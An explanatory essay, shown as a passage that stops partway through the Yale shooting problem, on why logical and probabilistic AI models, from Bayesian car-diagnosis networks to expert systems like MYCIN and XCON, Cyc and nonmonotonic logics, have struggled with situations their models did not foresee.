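# Why logical and probabilistic AI models have both struggled with unforeseen situations

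## What are logical and probabilistic models, and what makes a situation unforeseen?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a model is a simplified description of part of the world that a system uses to draw conclusions or choose actions. A logical model is a set of statements and rules from which the system deduces conclusions. A probabilistic model is a set of variables with a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of values the variables can take. The system updates this distribution as observations arrive. Researchers have used both kinds of model to build medical advisers, fault finders and robot controllers.

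Such systems have often done well on the cases their designers had in mind and badly on cases just outside that range, a weakness called brittleness. The systems engineer Kathryn Laskey (1991) described typical failures in *Conflict and Surprise*. A diagnosis program may confidently assign the wrong illness to a patient whose real disease is not in the program. A system that assesses threats from radar signals will mistake "ghost targets" for real ones if its designers never described the jamming device that creates them. The reasoning in such a program can be flawless, but the model leaves out the disease or device that produced the evidence.

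### Two models of a car that will not start

An introductory example in *Causal and Bayesian Networks* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2007) shows how this happens. A driver turns the key one morning and hears the starter turn, but the engine doesn't start. The battery must have power, since the starter turns. The most likely explanations are that someone stole the fuel overnight or that the spark plugs are dirty. The driver checks the fuel meter, sees that it shows half full, and decides to clean the plugs.

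Jensen and Nielsen reduce the case to four variables: whether the tank holds fuel (yes or no), whether the plugs are clean (yes or no), what the meter shows (full, half or empty) and whether the car starts (yes or no). These variables and their values are the model's vocabulary, and the model can represent nothing else. They allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 descriptions of a morning, and every real morning has to fit one of them. Practical models are larger but have the same form. A car diagnosis network designed by the company Norsys and documented by the University of Tennessee Health Science Center has 15 variables. Its spark plugs can be fouled, too wide or okay, and its headlights can be off, dim or bright.

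Besides a vocabulary, a model needs an inference rule, a procedure that leads from observations to conclusions. In a logical model that procedure is deduction: a statement follows from others if it is true in every case in which they are all true. From "if it rains, the lawn is wet" and "the lawn is not wet", to take Jensen and Nielsen's illustration, it follows that it is not raining. John McCarthy, in *Programs with Common Sense*, an early proposal for AI built on logic, described a program that would draw its conclusions from a list of premises in this way. For the car, four premises are enough:

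1. If the tank holds no fuel, the car does not start.
2. If the plugs are dirty, the car does not start.
3. If the tank holds fuel and the plugs are clean, the car starts.
4. If the meter shows half or full, the tank holds fuel.

The car does not start, so by rule 3 either the fuel is gone or the plugs are dirty. The meter shows half, so by rule 4 there is fuel. Given the rules, it is therefore certain that the plugs are dirty. Rule 3 amounts to a claim that the list of causes is complete. Rules 1 and 2 only go from cause to effect, so without rule 3 nobody could reason back from the dead engine to the plugs.

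The probabilistic model replaces the rules with probabilities. Jensen and Nielsen give the tank a 98% chance of holding fuel and the plugs a 96% chance of being clean. They chose these figures to avoid working with very small numbers. The car never starts without fuel. It fails to start 99% of the time with fuel and dirty plugs, and 1% of the time with fuel and clean plugs, which allows for causes that the model does not list. The meter reads half full on 60% of mornings when there is fuel and 0.1% of mornings when there is none.

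The inference rule here is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given that E has occurred. In practice one takes each possibility, multiplies its probability beforehand by the probability it gives to the observation, and then scales the products so that they add up to 1. When the car does not start, the calculation runs as follows.

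| Fuel | Plugs | Probability beforehand | Probability of no start | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | clean | 0.9408 | 0.01 | 0.0094 |
| yes | dirty | 0.0392 | 0.99 | 0.0388 |
| no | clean | 0.0192 | 1 | 0.0192 |
| no | dirty | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.0008 |

The products add up to 0.0682. The two rows with dirty plugs contribute 0.0396 of that, so the probability of dirty plugs rises from 4% to 58%. The probability of an empty tank rises from 2% to 29%. The meter reading then multiplies the rows with fuel by 0.60 and the rows without fuel by 0.001. After scaling, the probability of dirty plugs is 80% and that of an empty tank is less than 0.1%. The meter doesn't measure the plugs, so its reading makes dirty plugs more likely only by nearly ruling out an empty tank.

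### The potato in the tailpipe

Now suppose the tank is half full and the plugs are clean, but somebody has pushed a potato into the tailpipe, so the engine cannot run. Ginsberg and Smith (1988), in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit this example to McCarthy. It has become the standard example of the qualification problem, which is that an action's success depends on too many conditions to list. Ginsberg and Smith point out that part of the problem is that a model's language may be unable to express the obstacle, just as neither model of the car has a variable for the tailpipe.

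*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) separates known unknowns, the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, the aspects that its models do not capture. The state of the tank is a known unknown until the driver looks at the meter, whereas the potato is an unknown unknown. Here, a situation is unforeseen when its outcome depends on an unknown unknown. The term is relative to the model, since the person who wrote the rules may know about the potato trick and have left it out as too silly to include.

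An unforeseen situation is therefore different from a rare one. In Jensen and Nielsen's network, an empty tank combined with a meter that shows half has a probability of 0.00002, or two mornings in 100,000. The network still includes this combination, so if the driver opens the tank and finds it dry, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an empty tank to 1. No observation can raise the probability of the potato, because the network doesn't include it. On a street where children often play the trick, potatoes might be the most common cause of trouble and still be unforeseen. However, rare and unforeseen situations can look alike from within the model, since both tend to appear first as evidence that the model gives a low probability. Laskey suggests looking for independent evidence of some rare cause that the model does include. If such evidence turns up, the conflict between model and observations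 usually shrinks.

Her analysis also shows several ways a vocabulary can fall short. A listed variable may lack a value. For example, a tank full of water fits neither "holds fuel" nor "holds no fuel" as the rules use those words, and a plug that a thief has removed is not fouled, too wide or okay. A whole variable may be missing, as with the potato. Or all the variables and values may be present, but a relation between them has changed. If the meter's needle has jammed at half, the vocabulary can still describe the morning, but the table that links the meter to the fuel no longer holds. Laskey observes that one can redescribe a changed relation as a missing variable that has nearly always had the same value ("needle free", say). The distinction is still useful in practice, because checking the vocabulary for gaps will not reveal the jammed needle.

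### What comes out when the cause is missing

With the potato in place, a model might give no answer, a contradiction, or a confident wrong answer. The result depends on what the driver has observed so far and on small choices by whoever built the model.

Without rule 3, the logical model gives no conclusion about why the car will not start. The probabilistic model also fails to identify the cause. Once the driver has taken out the plugs and found them clean, the model gives a 99.7% probability that the car has fuel and clean plugs, which effectively rules out every listed cause. The driver learns that something else is wrong, but not what.

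With rule 3 in place, the same inspection leads to a contradiction, because fuel and clean plugs imply that the car starts, and it does not. Thielscher (2001), in *The Qualification Problem*, gives a similar example of a robot that stacks toy blocks. An axiom states that the robot can move a block whenever the block and its destination are clear. If both are clear and the move still fails, perhaps because the block has stuck to the table, the observation contradicts the axiom. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so the model is useless until someone repairs it. The probabilistic counterpart is evidence with a probability of zero. If Jensen and Nielsen had used 0 instead of 1% and made the meter infallible, the driver's observations together would have had a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule would have required dividing by zero.

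The models give the confident wrong answer earlier, before anyone has looked at the plugs. The logical model with rule 3 gives dirty plugs as a certainty. The probabilistic model gives them a probability of 80%, or 99.9% if the 1% is set to 0. The models would give the same results on a morning when the plugs really were dirty, so nothing in the output shows the error, which makes it a silent failure. Without the 1%, the probabilistic model is still wrong after the plugs are inspected. Once they turn out to be clean, an empty tank is the only possibility left in the table, so its probability rises to 100%, even though the meter shows half and the tank is half full.

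Rule 3 and a zero in the table both encode the assumption that the list of causes is complete, and they lead to the same mistakes. The choice between logic and probability therefore does not determine how a model fails.

### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage used the term "small world" for the restricted set of possibilities within which someone poses a decision problem. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out axioms for consistent choice under uncertainty. A person who obeys them acts as if she had a probability for every relevant state of the world and updated those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. On Binmore's reading, this is because the decision-maker has to work out in advance what she would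 believe after every piece of information she might receive, and revise her opinions until they all fit together. That is feasible only where the possibilities are few enough to examine. Savage contrasted the proverb "Look before you leap" with the saying that one can cross a bridge when one comes to it, in a passage that his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

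Laskey took over the term for AI systems and shifted its meaning somewhat. Savage's small world limits where one ought to apply the theory. Hers is simply what an inference program contains, however large the world in which people use it. She imagines the program's small world inside a larger one, with extra values and extra variables, and writes the true probability of a state of affairs x as

P(x) = (1 − ε) × Pₐ(x) + ε × Pₒ(x).

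Here Pₐ is the model the builder wrote down, Pₒ describes how things go when the model's assumptions fail, and ε is the small probability that they do fail. As long as ε is tiny, Pₐ is a good approximation. Evidence can change that. After the system observes e, the odds that the assumptions have failed are

ε / (1 − ε) × Pₒ(e) / Pₐ(e).

The car example shows how fast these odds can change. We use the version of the network without the 1% and assume that the tailpipe is blocked on one morning in 10,000. The driver observes a dead engine, a meter at half and clean plugs. Under the model, only an empty tank with a faulty meter could produce these observations, and their probability is about 0.000019. With a potato in the tailpipe, their probability is about 0.56, roughly 29,000 times as high. The observations raise the chance that the morning lies outside the small world from 0.01% to about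 75%. So a model that is right on nearly every morning can still be wrong on most mornings with observations like these.

The program cannot calculate this sum, because the sum requires Pₒ, which the builder left out. As Laskey notes, anyone who had Pₒ would already have revised the model. The statistician George Barnard had earlier raised a more general form of this worry with Savage, in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He argued that probabilities add up to one only if all possibilities are taken into account, and that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

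### Three periods of AI research

Dietterich divides the history of AI into periods of knowns and unknowns. He calls 1958 to 1984 the period of the known knowns, when researchers worked on theorem proving, planning in fully visible worlds of toy blocks, and games such as checkers and chess. All the facts of a chess game are on the board, so a program can be uncertain about the best move only because it has not finished computing. Around 1980, researchers began to work on problems such as medical diagnosis, where symptoms and laboratory tests leave the disease uncertain, and Judea Pearl and colleagues developed practical ways to handle probabilities over large sets of variables. This opened the period of the known unknowns, which Dietterich extends to the time of his writing. He then announces a third period, the unknown unknowns, in which researchers must find ways for systems to act robustly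 when something outside the model matters.

The first two labels describe work that people had done, while the third was still largely a research program in 2017. Unknown unknowns had already caused trouble before the third period. Thielscher recalls the early robot Shakey, which planned its own actions and pushed regular toy blocks around in a closed environment, where its designers didn't need to account for outside disturbances. The qualification problem, named some years later in 1977, was an obstacle to repeating Shakey's success in open environments.

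## Why did rule-based expert systems fail outside the cases they were built for?

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow field. Keeping to a narrow field avoids much of the trouble robots had in open environments, because the designers can hope to list most of what matters. One of the best-known expert systems is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan designed at Stanford University in the 1970s. It advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Its developers tested it carefully and later wrote at length about its faults, so its success and limits are unusually well documented.

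### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reproduces one that links steroid drugs to certain bacteria. Rule 543 has four conditions:

1. The infection that requires therapy is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

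If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). The numbers are certainty factors, which express the strength of the evidence but are not probabilities. Otherwise MYCIN resembled the logical model of the car. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by its developers, MYCIN's only rule of inference was to conclude B from A and "if A, then B".

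MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining. It started from a goal, looked for rules whose conclusions were relevant to it, and treated each condition of those rules as a new goal. When it had no more rules to apply, it asked the physician. The top goal was to choose a therapy. One step was to decide which bacteria the drugs should cover on circumstantial evidence alone, and for that MYCIN tried about 40 rules like rule 543.

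Clancey shows part of a consultation about a patient named J. Smith. MYCIN has already established the first three conditions of rule 543, so it checks the fourth, which is whether Smith has received corticosteroids. Under rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received them, so MYCIN checks whether Smith is immunosuppressed. Under rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defenses against infection, is not immunosuppressed. MYCIN's next question to the physician is whether Smith is a compromised host, and the physician answers no. MYCIN then concludes that Smith is not immunosuppressed and therefore has not received corticosteroids. The fourth condition is not met, so rule 543 adds no bacteria to the list.

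If the physician types "why" in response to the question, MYCIN displays this chain of rules. The program relies on the answer to a broader question and on two rules it treats as certain, rather than on a direct question about steroids.

### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN did very well within its field. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its prescriptions for meningitis with those of physicians. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of viral, fungal, tuberculous and other bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the hospital had given made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions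 then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
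| Faculty specialists (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The best of the faculty specialists scored 62.5%, just below MYCIN. The study covered only ten cases, which Yu and colleagues name as its main limitation, so small gaps in this ranking mean little. But MYCIN clearly performed at the level of specialists. In the three cases where its treatment lacked majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone and most of the raters who disagreed wanted two drugs, which is the kind of dispute specialists have with one another.

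Yu and colleagues attribute part of MYCIN's success to thoroughness. They quote a maxim among physicians, "One has to think of the disease to recognize it", and note that a rare disease stays in a program once someone has entered it. Five of the seven missed causes in the table came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, where a week of headache before admission was a subtle clue of the kind that MYCIN's rules always took into account.

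This is an advantage with rare diseases that the rules cover. The evaluation could not show what MYCIN would do with anything else, because the hospital had already established that all ten patients had infectious meningitis.

### Cholera and measles

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes how MYCIN handles a case outside its field. When a user tells the program that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

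Cholera causes diarrhea severe enough to kill within that time, so the diarrhea itself needs treatment. MYCIN's rules could not express this because, as McCarthy points out, its vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. MYCIN could represent which drug acts against which organism, but not whether the patient would live long enough to benefit. Nothing in the program contradicted the recommendation, so MYCIN printed it just as it would have printed good advice for meningitis.

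Gaps in MYCIN's list of 120 organisms were much less dangerous. The list did not include the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, because researchers came to understand the disease only after MYCIN was complete. When a user typed in the name of a bacterium that was not on the list, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". This message was unhelpful, but it showed the physician that the program had reached its limit. The cholera bacterium was evidently on the list, so the cholera consultation went ahead and failed without warning.

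How much this mattered depended on the user. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhea needed treatment and look elsewhere for a treatment. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. Some of the medical experts he consulted would have sold the program to doctors if someone kept it up to date with new diseases and drugs. Others thought it was far from ready for anything but experiments, because it did not recognize its own limitations.

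The other famous example is an anecdote the computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to tell, in which a program for diagnosing skin diseases concluded that his car had measles. Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), reports it as a real event of the 1980s involving his Chevrolet, but does not name the program. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, presents the story as hypothetical, saying that such a program "might decide" that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. In another version, from Lenat's talk *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, given at about the same time, someone asks MYCIN about a broken bicycle and is told what kind of meningitis it has. The story is therefore weak evidence that any particular program made this mistake.

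Rule-based expert systems could lack facts that their designers took for granted. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, for example, did not include the fact that only living things get diseases, because its designers expected every case to be a patient. Its questions about age and the color and location of spots could all be answered for a rusty car. The answers would not distinguish the car from a child with a rash, because the program had no variable for what kind of thing it was examining.

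Lenat and Feigenbaum observe that people are brittle too, but that they are competent across a wider range of problems and their performance declines more gradually outside it. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with other products from the same manufacturer, and finally on turning the device off and on again. An expert system like MYCIN had no such general knowledge to use when its rules did not apply.

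### Rules without reasons

The cholera case fell outside the field MYCIN was designed for, but William Clancey found a related weakness within that field while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Students need to know why a rule holds, and MYCIN's rules didn't contain this information.

His main example is MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth, and people regard blackened teeth as a serious disadvantage. The rule leaves out this reasoning and includes only the child's age and the prohibition. Suppose a child has an infection that may be fatal and that tetracycline would cure. A physician who knows the reason for the rule can see that discolored teeth are better than death, and may deliberately break it. MYCIN could not make this comparison because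 it had no record of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

Leaving out the intermediate steps was usually sensible because, as Clancey explains, they tend to stay the same from one case to the next. When he asked physicians to justify rules they themselves followed, they often could not, or gave hesitant explanations after a long pause. Such a rule is a shortcut that works as long as the omitted steps hold, which they may not in an unforeseen situation.

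A form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among patients who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally caught it. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. Clancey says that such a case "violates all the rules", even though the disease behaved normally once the fungus arrived. An expert who understands that travel matters only because it brings people into contact with the fungus can look for another route of exposure. The expert system MYCIN could not reason this way because it had associations between observations and diseases but no description of how an infection takes place.

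The arrangement of a rule's conditions could also hide assumptions. Rule 535 treats alcoholism as evidence for certain bacteria, but only if the patient is over 17. Clancey explains that the age condition reflects a social assumption that minors are not alcoholics. For a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, the rule fails at the age condition and never checks for alcoholism, so the program overlooks the drinking even though its vocabulary includes everything relevant.

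*Major Lessons from This Work* adds that MYCIN's rules had the same form whatever kind of knowledge they expressed. The form "if A, then there is evidence for B" can express a definition (*E. coli* are rod-shaped), a causal fact (a certain drug can cause deafness) or a pattern that is presumably due to chance (left-handed people at one hospital have had more than their share of *E. coli* infections). Only the definition is sure to hold at another hospital, but a program that stores all three in the same way has no basis for treating one as more reliable than another in new surroundings.

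Recording the reasons behind the rules would not have easily solved the problem. Clancey observes that experts mostly diagnose by direct association and turn to causal reasoning when something puzzles them or when they want to check a conclusion. A program that worked through every causal step would be slow at ordinary cases, and it could not confirm many of the steps, because a physician often infers how an organism entered the body only after identifying it.

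### The work of adding rules

When an expert system fails on a case, an obvious fix is to add a rule, and MYCIN's developers worked this way from the start. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the project, describes the cycle. A specialist proposes a rule, a programmer enters it and reruns old cases to check that nothing has broken, and the specialist then tries new cases until something goes wrong. The cycle ends when a substantial number of new cases have produced no problems. This procedure finds only the gaps that a test case happens to expose.

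Building an expert system depends on test cases because experts cannot simply list what they know. *Interaction with Expert*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, describes a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever and heart symptoms. A diagnostic program ranked lung cancer first, with a certainty of 0.81. The physician who had supplied the program's knowledge agreed that the symptoms fitted, but said that nobody would expect lung cancer in a patient so young. She had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. The physician had not thought to mention the age limit until the program made this mistake.

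Lenat's talk shows why such repairs tend to continue. Under one plausible rule, if the doctor asks whether a patient has X and the patient says yes or no, the answer is true. Sooner or later someone lies about a history of insanity in the family, and the maintainers add "unless X is something the patient could lie about". Later they find another exception, so the qualification problem recurs as continuing maintenance work. The added condition concerns human behavior rather than medicine specifically, which is one reason the expert left it out.

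New rules can also affect old ones. The MYCIN team had assumed that experts could write each rule without looking at the others or considering how the program combined them. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that neither assumption always held. Some experts had to compare a new rule with similar existing ones before judging how strong to make it, and they sometimes needed to understand how the program would use it.

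The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a program called R1, later XCON, to add missing parts to customers' orders for VAX computers and work out how everything fitted together. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) reports that a typical computer system had about 90 components and that DEC's factories had used the program regularly since January 1980. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes the program's growth from roughly 700 rules to about 3,500, which took more than 50 person-years. That is about one new rule per person per week, although the effort also included other work, such as rewriting the underlying software to run faster.

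Bobrow and colleagues also sort about 2,500 of the new rules by purpose. Slightly under half refined what the program already did, mostly in major ways. About 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task to work such as laying cables and arranging equipment on the floor. So even a perfect set of rules in 1980 would have needed a large extension within a few years, because the company changed its products and wanted the program to do more.

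XCON was nevertheless a success. It configured more than 97% of the orders for VAX-11 systems, faster and more accurately than before, and Bobrow and colleagues judged it well worth the high cost of maintenance. The circumstances were favorable because DEC decided which parts existed and so could learn of most changes in advance, whereas a physician gets no notice of a new disease. It also helped that DEC assigned specific people to correct each type of error. Even so, DEC almost canceled the project three times, according to Bobrow and colleagues, because people expected an "expert" system to be right from the beginning and the prototype kept making mistakes.

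### Cyc and the attempt to add common sense

Patching each program separately means writing the same everyday facts repeatedly. In 1984 Lenat left Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, where he started Cyc, a project to record these facts once for every program to use. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argue that a large enough store of knowledge would remedy both brittleness and the difficulty of acquiring knowledge. When people's specialized knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once. They also draw analogies with distant subjects, as when a doctor thinks of treatment as warfare and tries to "contain" an infection. A program with such a store could do both. New knowledge would also become easier to add, since almost any new entry would resemble an existing one that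 could be copied and edited.

Lenat explained in a talk how this might have helped with the rule about patients' answers. His earlier program EURISKO prompted the person entering the rule to explain each unfamiliar term. Asking a question is a kind of communication, which succeeds only under certain conditions, such as that the listener understands and the speaker wants to convey the truth. By negating these conditions one at a time, the program produced about half a dozen ways the rule could fail, including that the patient had lied or that the doctor had misunderstood. The designers had not thought of all of them beforehand. This is a promising way to find unlisted exceptions, but it only finds those that follow from general conditions already in the system.

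The team decided what to enter by looking at encyclopedia articles and asking what the writers assumed readers knew. For example, a reader who learns that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that the news saddened Wellington can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon, but must know that people have to be alive to feel sad and that they live only once. Lenat expected to need about half a million such facts and 250 person-years of work.

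*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the Cyc project had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written assertions after 100 person-years of work. Two of the assertions are that one has to be awake to eat, and that one can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat notes that these are true only by default, since surgeons do see hearts. Cyc therefore attached each assertion to contexts in which it held, and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion. To get a more expressive language and greater speed, the designers also gave up the guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that followed from its assertions, so it could contain the fact needed to avoid a mistake and still fail to use it.

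By then Cyc had several working prototypes. One checked personnel records and flagged employees listed as hired before they were born, and another gathered information from several databases to fill in a table. Work on most of the applications Lenat listed had not yet begun. He still expected that the hand-written knowledge would soon let the system learn much more by reading. Cyc eventually grew to some 30 million assertions, which took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

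Critics point out that Cyc never took off as expected, and that its known commercial uses relied on standard expert-system methods. In NLM's *Computers versus Common Sense* (2009), the announcement of a lecture at the US National Library of Medicine, Lenat was still describing the lack of common sense as a problem being solved, though decades later than expected. On this reading, Cyc shows that writing down common sense by hand does not produce a generally capable system, even at a very large scale.

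Defenders of Cyc point to what the project produced. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that techniques with roots in the project, including ways to represent context and organize hierarchies, have touched most people's lives. According to the magazine, the organizations that sought Cyc's help include the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic. Near the end of his life, Lenat argued that combining large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a system like Cyc would make the models more trustworthy.

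The critics are right that the take-off Lenat predicted did not happen. Neither Cyc's client list nor its number of assertions can show whether its knowledge makes an expert system less brittle. A direct test would connect Cyc to a program like MYCIN, present cases that the designers of both had never considered, and count how many silent failures remained. Lenat's 1995 account describes prototypes and plans for applications, but no such test.

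## Can a logic allow for exceptions that nobody has listed?

The maintainers of an expert system add an "unless" clause to a rule each time a case reveals another exception. In the late 1970s, several researchers tried to replace these with a single general clause, "unless something prevents it", and to develop a logic that programs could use to reason with it.

### What a description of an action leaves out

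McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates the qualification problem with a rowboat. People can cross a river in it only if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. A rule that included every such condition would be almost impossible to apply, because a program would have to confirm each one before concluding anything. Even then, somebody could think of another condition.

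The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it the new color, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its color. One can add a "frame axiom" stating that it does not, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N such axioms, or nearly 10,000 for 100 of each. Researchers wanted a single default instead, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action is assumed not to change a property unless there is evidence that it does. This default also has open-ended exceptions, since an object may change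 color when someone moves it into a pot of paint.

The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives Lin's example of a suitcase that is open exactly when both its locks are open. If the left lock is already open, opening the right one also opens the suitcase, although the rule for opening a lock mentions only the lock. A program that applies the law of inertia too simply will conclude that the suitcase stays closed.

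### Why deduction cannot take anything back

Classical logic cannot express an open-ended "unless" because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If q follows from a set of premises A, and B contains all of A, then q also follows from B, because every premise used to prove q from A is also in B.

Suppose a program has the premise that the car starts whenever the driver turns the key. It deduces that the car will start when the driver turns the key this morning. If it then learns that there is a potato in the tailpipe, the proof is still valid. If it learns that the car did not start, it has a contradiction. Writing every condition into the premise would avoid this but bring back the qualification problem.

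McCarthy makes the same point with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A "dunce" suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. The puzzle neither mentions nor excludes a bridge. When the questioner rules out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and when he hears the official solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. His objections are all sound by the standards of classical deduction, but he isn't willing to assume that nothing else is relevant. A logic that permits this assumption, and lets it be dropped if it turns out to be wrong, is called nonmonotonic.

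### Three ways to assume that nothing else matters

The simplest approach is the closed-world assumption, under which a system treats a statement as false unless it is known to be true. If an airline database contains no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, the system concludes that there is none. If someone enters such a flight, the conclusion changes. This works well when people keep the list complete. If somebody forgets to enter a flight, the system wrongly concludes that it doesn't exist and gives no sign of the error.

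Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) restricts the assumption to chosen rules. A default rule has the form "if α holds, and β is consistent with everything believed, conclude γ". In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) give the example of a student who typically meets his adviser on Thursdays. He can conclude that they will meet next Thursday, and withdraw that conclusion if he learns that the adviser will be away.

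Defaults can conflict. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Whichever default a program applies first blocks the other, so there are two coherent sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions. Hanks and McDermott accept only conclusions that belong to every extension, so they conclude nothing about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

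McCarthy's own proposal, circumscription, is to assume that a property holds only of the things that must have it, given the facts. One way to picture this is to consider every scenario that the premises allow. (Logicians call these scenarios "models", in a different sense of the word from the one used so far.) A scenario drops out if another is possible in which the property holds of only some of the same things and of nothing else. The program then concludes whatever is true in all the scenarios that remain. McCarthy wrote this as a formula. If A(P) stands for the premises about a property P, then for any property Φ,

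A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if Φ satisfies the premises in place of P, and everything with Φ has P, then everything with P has Φ. So no property narrower than P satisfies the premises. For example, if the premises state only that A, B and C are blocks, circumscription lets us conclude that there are no other blocks. If they state only that A or B is a block, we can conclude that exactly one of them is.

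In the river example, the premise is that a boat can be used to cross unless something prevents it. If the facts do not imply that something does, circumscribing the things that prevent it leads to the conclusion that there are none. McCarthy considers this inference safe in a puzzle, where by convention nothing unmentioned exists, but only a conjecture on a real river bank. A cautious program could look for more facts before acting on that conjecture.

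### The car starts unless something is abnormal

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, based most of his examples on minimizing abnormality. In this style, the rule for the car is:

If the driver turns the key and nothing is abnormal, the car starts.

When the driver turns the key, the rule allows three scenarios: nothing is abnormal and the car starts, something is abnormal but the car still starts, or something is abnormal and the car does not start. Only the first has no abnormality, so circumscription keeps that one and predicts that the car will start. If the car then fails to start, only the third scenario fits the facts, so the program withdraws its prediction and concludes that something is abnormal. This avoids a contradiction but does not identify what is wrong.

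Listing the known faults is of limited help. The table below assumes that there are three possible abnormalities (no fuel, dirty plugs and "something else") and that a meter reading of half proves there is fuel.

| What the program has learned so far | Smallest sets of abnormalities that fit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The driver turns the key | none | The car will start |
| The car does not start | no fuel; dirty plugs; something else | Exactly one of the three is present |
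| The meter shows half | dirty plugs; something else | The plugs are dirty or something else is wrong |
| The plugs are clean | something else | Something else is wrong |

This is better than the earlier logical model, which implied that the plugs were at fault and then led to a contradiction. If there is a potato in the tailpipe, every conclusion after the first row is true, but the driver learns from the last one only that the cause is not on the list.

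The method is also biased toward single faults. If the driver finds the tank dry, circumscription implies that the plugs are clean, because an empty tank is enough to explain why the car didn't start, even though nobody has checked the plugs.

A plain default rule would do less. Suppose the rule is "when the driver turns the key, conclude that the car starts if that is consistent with everything else". If the car fails to start, the rule no longer applies, so the program gives up its prediction and concludes nothing about a fault.

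### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy and others expected these methods to solve the frame problem too, by treating every change as an abnormality and keeping abnormalities to a minimum. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University checked whether they did. (McDermott, who is not the McDermott who wrote about R1, had himself published one of the first nonmonotonic logics with Jon Doyle.) Their example became known as the Yale shooting problem, and a revised version of their prize-winning paper appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). It has four premises:

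1. At the start, a certain person is alive.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
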